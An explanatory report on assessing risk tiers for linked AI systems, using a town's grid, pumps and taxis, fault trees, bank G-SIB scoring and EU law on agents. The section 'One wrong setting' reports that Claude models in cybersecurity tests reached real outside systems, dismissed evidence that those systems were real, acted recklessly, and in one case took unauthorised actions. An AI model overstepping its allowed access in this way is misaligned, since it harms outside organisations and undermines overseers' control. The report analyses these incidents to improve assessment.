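The grid controller, the pumps and the taxis each have an expected loss of $100,000 when measured alone, so each belongs in Tier 2. As before, a failure of all three in the same year costs $1 billion. The next table gives the correct tier for the three together in five versions of the town, and the tier under each of the three simpler rules.

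| Version of the town | Combined expected loss | Correct tier | Highest tier of any part | Sum of separate losses | One tier higher if linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | $301,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grid warns the pumps of outages | $250,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Shared model causes a tenth of failures | $1.27 million | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Grid failures spread | $2.9 million | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
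| Shared model causes every failure | $10 million | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Taking the highest tier is the easiest rule to apply, because it needs only the tiers that inspectors have already assigned. The ARC scoresheet uses this rule for groups of agents. But the rule doesn't account for how the systems are linked or how many there are. Six unconnected systems like the town's would have a combined expected loss of about $600,000, which is Tier 3, yet the rule would leave them in Tier 2.

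Adding scores accounts for the number of systems if the scores are losses in the same unit. The sum is still $300,000 in every row, because tests of separate systems don't measure the effects of links between them. Adding tier numbers would be much worse, because four Tier 1 systems would equal one Tier 4 system, even though the four together cause less than $200,000 in losses a year on average and the Tier 4 system causes at least $5 million.

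Raising the tier requires a list of links and shared components. The rule correctly raises the tier for the shared model and the spreading failures, but it also raises the town's tier for a warning signal that makes the pumps safer. An operator who wanted to stay in Tier 2 would have a reason to leave the signal out. Raising the tier by one step is also too little when the shared model causes every failure. Almost every AI system shares a power supply or a cloud provider with others, so a strict regulator would raise the tier of nearly all of them, and the tiers would no longer distinguish between systems.

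Modelling the joint system would give the correct tier in every row, but only because the table assumes that we know the chance of joint failure and how much damage it would do. With real systems, the tier can depend on a guess. In the town with the shared forecasting model, the combination moves from Tier 2 to Tier 3 once the model causes slightly more than 2% of each system's failures. That share is unknown, so two competent analysts could put the same combination in different tiers.

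A regulator could use the rules in sequence to save effort. Every combination would start in the tier of its most dangerous member. If a list of links showed a shared component or a route for failures to spread, the regulator would raise the tier provisionally. The operator could then pay for a joint model to show that the link is harmless or protective. This puts the cost on the party most likely to have the data, but that party would also have an interest in the result, so someone else should check it.

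### Fault trees and stress tests

Engineers often model a joint system with a *fault tree*. They start with an outcome they want to avoid and work backwards through the events that could cause it. An "or" gate means any one of the events below it is enough, and an "and" gate means all of them must happen.

Suppose the town loses its water if the pumps break down, or if a blackout happens while the tanks are low. Pump breakdowns and blackouts each happen in 1% of years. If the tanks are low 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, the "and" gate contributes 1% × 10%, or 0.1%, and the chance of losing water is about 1.1% a year. But if one bad forecast tends to cause both the blackout and the low tanks, the tanks might be low in 80% of blackouts. The "and" gate then contributes 0.8%, and the total rises to about 1.8%.

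An analyst who multiplied the separate probabilities would therefore miss much of the risk, even if every gate were in the right place. The usual remedy is to draw the shared cause as a separate event that feeds both branches. A basic fault tree also contains only the events the analyst thought of, and it handles feedback poorly because it has no natural way to show prices and demand changing each other.

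In a *stress test*, analysts choose a severe but plausible event and work out what it would do to the whole combination. The town could simulate two four-hour power cuts an hour apart on the coldest evening of the year, with all three controllers running together. A stress test doesn't need a probability, which helps when there is no failure history. But without a probability it can't produce an expected loss, so the town would have to base its tiers on the damage in the scenario.

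*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes doing something similar nationally. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If several insurers priced the same scenario separately, the spread of their estimates would also show roughly how uncertain the loss is.

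### How regulators score the largest banks

Bank regulators have ranked connected institutions since 2011, when the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, first listed the banks whose failure could damage the world economy. The scoring method is in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, part of the international standards for bank regulation. It gives equal weight to five categories:

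- **Size:** the bank's total exposures.
- **Interconnectedness:** what it owes to other financial institutions, what they owe to it, and the securities it has issued.
- **Substitutability:** how much it does of work that other banks would struggle to take over, such as processing payments and holding clients' assets.
- **Complexity:** its holdings of derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities for trading or sale.
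- **Cross-border activity:** its claims and debts outside its home country.

For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks, then multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. They average the indicators within each category, with some weighted less in substitutability, then average the five categories. An imaginary bank might score as follows:

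| Category | Share of the total | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3% | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | 2.5% | 250 |
| Substitutability | 10% | 1,000, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | 3% | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | 4% | 400 |
| **Average** | | **350** |

The score determines the bank's level, or "bucket", and its capital surcharge, which is extra money from shareholders that the bank must have to absorb losses, set as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. The table lists the Basel Committee's surcharge for each bucket and the number of banks in each bucket in November 2026, as reported in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

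| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The imaginary bank belongs in bucket 3. If it had $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would need an extra $20 billion of capital. Regulators deliberately keep the top bucket empty to warn JPMorgan how much more capital it would need if it grew further. If a bank ever enters that bucket, regulators will add another with a surcharge of 4.5%.

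Banks move between buckets. Walker (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that BNP Paribas's surcharge will rise to 2% and MUFG's will fall to 1%. Every listed bank, whatever its bucket, also faces closer supervision and must plan for its own orderly failure, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

The scores rank banks by how much damage their failure would do. They deliberately leave out the probability of failure, which the surcharge is meant to reduce. The Basel Committee chose indicators partly because it considered them more robust than the models then available. So even regulators with detailed accounts from every large bank chose not to rank banks using a full model of the banking system as a whole.

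Supervisors can override a score only in rare cases and with documented evidence. A bank's home regulator needs a stronger justification for lowering its surcharge than for raising it. AI regulators would need a similar rule if governments wanted to protect their national suppliers.

### What carries over to AI

The bank method's most useful feature for AI is that it counts each institution's connections in its score. A regulator could score an AI supplier on how many people and essential services rely on it, how many other systems exchange data with it, how long customers would need to replace it, and how many countries it serves. The surcharge would need a different form, because capital can cover the losses from a failure but can't keep a water supply running. Suppliers or operators in higher tiers might instead have to keep trained staff, manual controls or a tested backup.

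The main obstacle is a lack of data, because companies rarely record how their AI systems depend on other companies' systems. A water utility may not know which model its supplier uses, let alone whether the neighbouring grid uses it too. Banks do record what they owe one another, and the Basel Committee calculates scores from figures that banks supply and national authorities validate. Debts between banks are also measured in money, whereas there is no common unit for adding together links as different as a price signal and a shared forecasting model.

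Copying the formula unchanged would cause another problem. A bank's substitutability score cannot exceed 500 points and makes up a fifth of the average, so it can add at most 100 points to the final score, while the cutoff for the list is 130. An irreplaceable institution that was small and simple would therefore miss the list unless supervisors stepped in. The supplier of the town's forecasting model could be that kind of company.

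The scores are also shares of a total, so if every bank doubled its dealings with the others, every interconnectedness score would stay the same, even though a failure could spread more easily. AI regulators would also need to measure the total number of connections, since it is probably growing across the whole economy.

Finally, the formula ranks banks one at a time. None of its 13 indicators measures whether two banks hold the same investments, so several banks below the cutoff could still fail together. Similarly, several small utilities could fail together if they all used copies of one defective AI model.

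The weights and surcharges are policy choices, and they change. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated in March that its proposed changes to the US surcharge would cut the largest banks' main capital requirement by 3.8%, though none of those banks would have become easier to replace. Any AI score would face the same kind of revision and lobbying.

### Combinations under EU law

European law has no equivalent method for a group of AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the rules in April 2026 and found that even the number of systems in a product can be unclear. An agent that delegates to three specialist agents could count as one system or four, depending partly on whether companies sell the specialists separately. That number determines whether the provider needs one assessment or several.

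Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But Nannini and colleagues found no rule for what the risk assessment should cover, or how to combine the results, when agents from several providers delegate work to one another. They also found no EU instrument that sets out the risks of such compound systems, which can cause harm even when every part complies with the law.

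In the town, the suppliers of the grid controller, the pumps, the taxis and the forecasting model could each produce a complete assessment. They would have no required method for deciding which company should examine a power cut that happens while the tanks are low.

The gap is wider for agents that choose their tools while running. The Act requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, but a provider can't sign one with a company whose service its agent hasn't yet discovered. After sale, providers must also monitor how their systems interact with other AI systems, but the Act gives them no way to make the tool suppliers cooperate.

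These findings describe the law in April 2026, when the relevant technical standards were still drafts. Nannini and colleagues reported that the drafts did not cover agents delegating to other agents, and that the European standards bodies hoped to finish them in the last quarter of 2026. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had started an initiative on agent standards in February and was asking for information about threats and controls.

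EU financial regulators went further in November 2025, when they published a list of critical technology suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. They judged each supplier by its systemic role, how easily customers could replace it and whether it supported essential functions. These criteria resemble the ones for banks and could cover an AI supplier that many banks share. The list would not help the town, though, because the law applies only to finance.

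### One wrong setting

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

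The incidents involved four different models, but one outside company had built all the tests. The models had the same abilities whether the connection was open or closed, so a tier based only on abilities would not have changed. The danger to outsiders did change, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. A tier therefore has to apply to a deployment, including its connections and safeguards.

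The danger of a combination still depends partly on the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described three of the cases in July, when the company considered them closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly by dismissing evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of one test, the model from the worst incident was willing to take severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. An assessor who looked only at the connection would have ranked all three models the same.

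Better isolation would not have prevented every such case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), one of the same models also took unauthorised actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Both tests were unusual because the models had been told to attack something and lacked their normal safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe, but many of those transcripts came from work with no open connection, so the search doesn't measure how often a connected model would misbehave.

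An assessor should check connections instead of relying on a description of them. A test from inside the supposedly sealed environment could have revealed the open connection before the models started work. If a single setting separates a low tier from a high one, the assessor could assign the higher tier until a second, independent barrier is in place.

### Where to stop

A common objection to assessing whole systems is that the work never ends. The town's pumps depend on the grid, which depends on gas pipelines, which depend on satellites and banks. Agents make this worse. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that can choose among *k* tools at each of *n* steps has up to *k*ⁿ possible paths. With ten tools and six steps, there are up to a million paths.

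An assessor doesn't have to examine every path, only enough to decide on a tier. One workable rule is to follow a link only while it could change the tier:

1. Calculate how far the combination is from the next tier up.
2. For each remaining link, estimate the most it could add, using deliberately pessimistic figures.
3. Leave out the smallest links, as long as their combined total is less than the distance to the next tier.

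The town with the shared forecasting model has an expected loss of $1.27 million, which is $3.73 million below the Tier 4 threshold. Suppose a cinema loses $100,000 in ticket sales whenever any of the three systems fails. At least one fails in no more than 3% of years, so the cinema adds at most $3,000 a year to the expected loss. A thousand links of that size would add at most $3 million, so the assessor could leave them all out without changing the tier.

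A chemical plant may need the town's power and water to cool its tanks. If losing all three systems could cause a $5 billion accident there, and they fail together about once in a thousand years, the plant could add $5 million a year to the expected loss. That is enough to move the combination into Tier 4, so the assessor has to find out whether the plant has its own generator and water supply.

If tiers are based on the probability of a catastrophe, the assessor would ask whether a link could raise that probability above the limit. A very unlikely link might then matter even if it adds little to the expected loss.

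The same approach makes agents easier to manage. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers list everything an agent can do outside its own software, along with the data, systems and people it can affect. An assessor can limit the possible damage by restricting those actions, without predicting the steps that lead to them. A float switch like the one suggested for the town's tanks would do this, as long as the agent couldn't disable it.

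The rule depends on honest worst-case estimates, and it can't account for a link that nobody knows about. It may also miss two links that are harmless separately but disastrous together, so the assessor should consider links as a group when they share a component or affect the same service. When someone adds a link, the assessor needs to redo only the part of the calculation that the link affects, unless the town was already close to the next tier.
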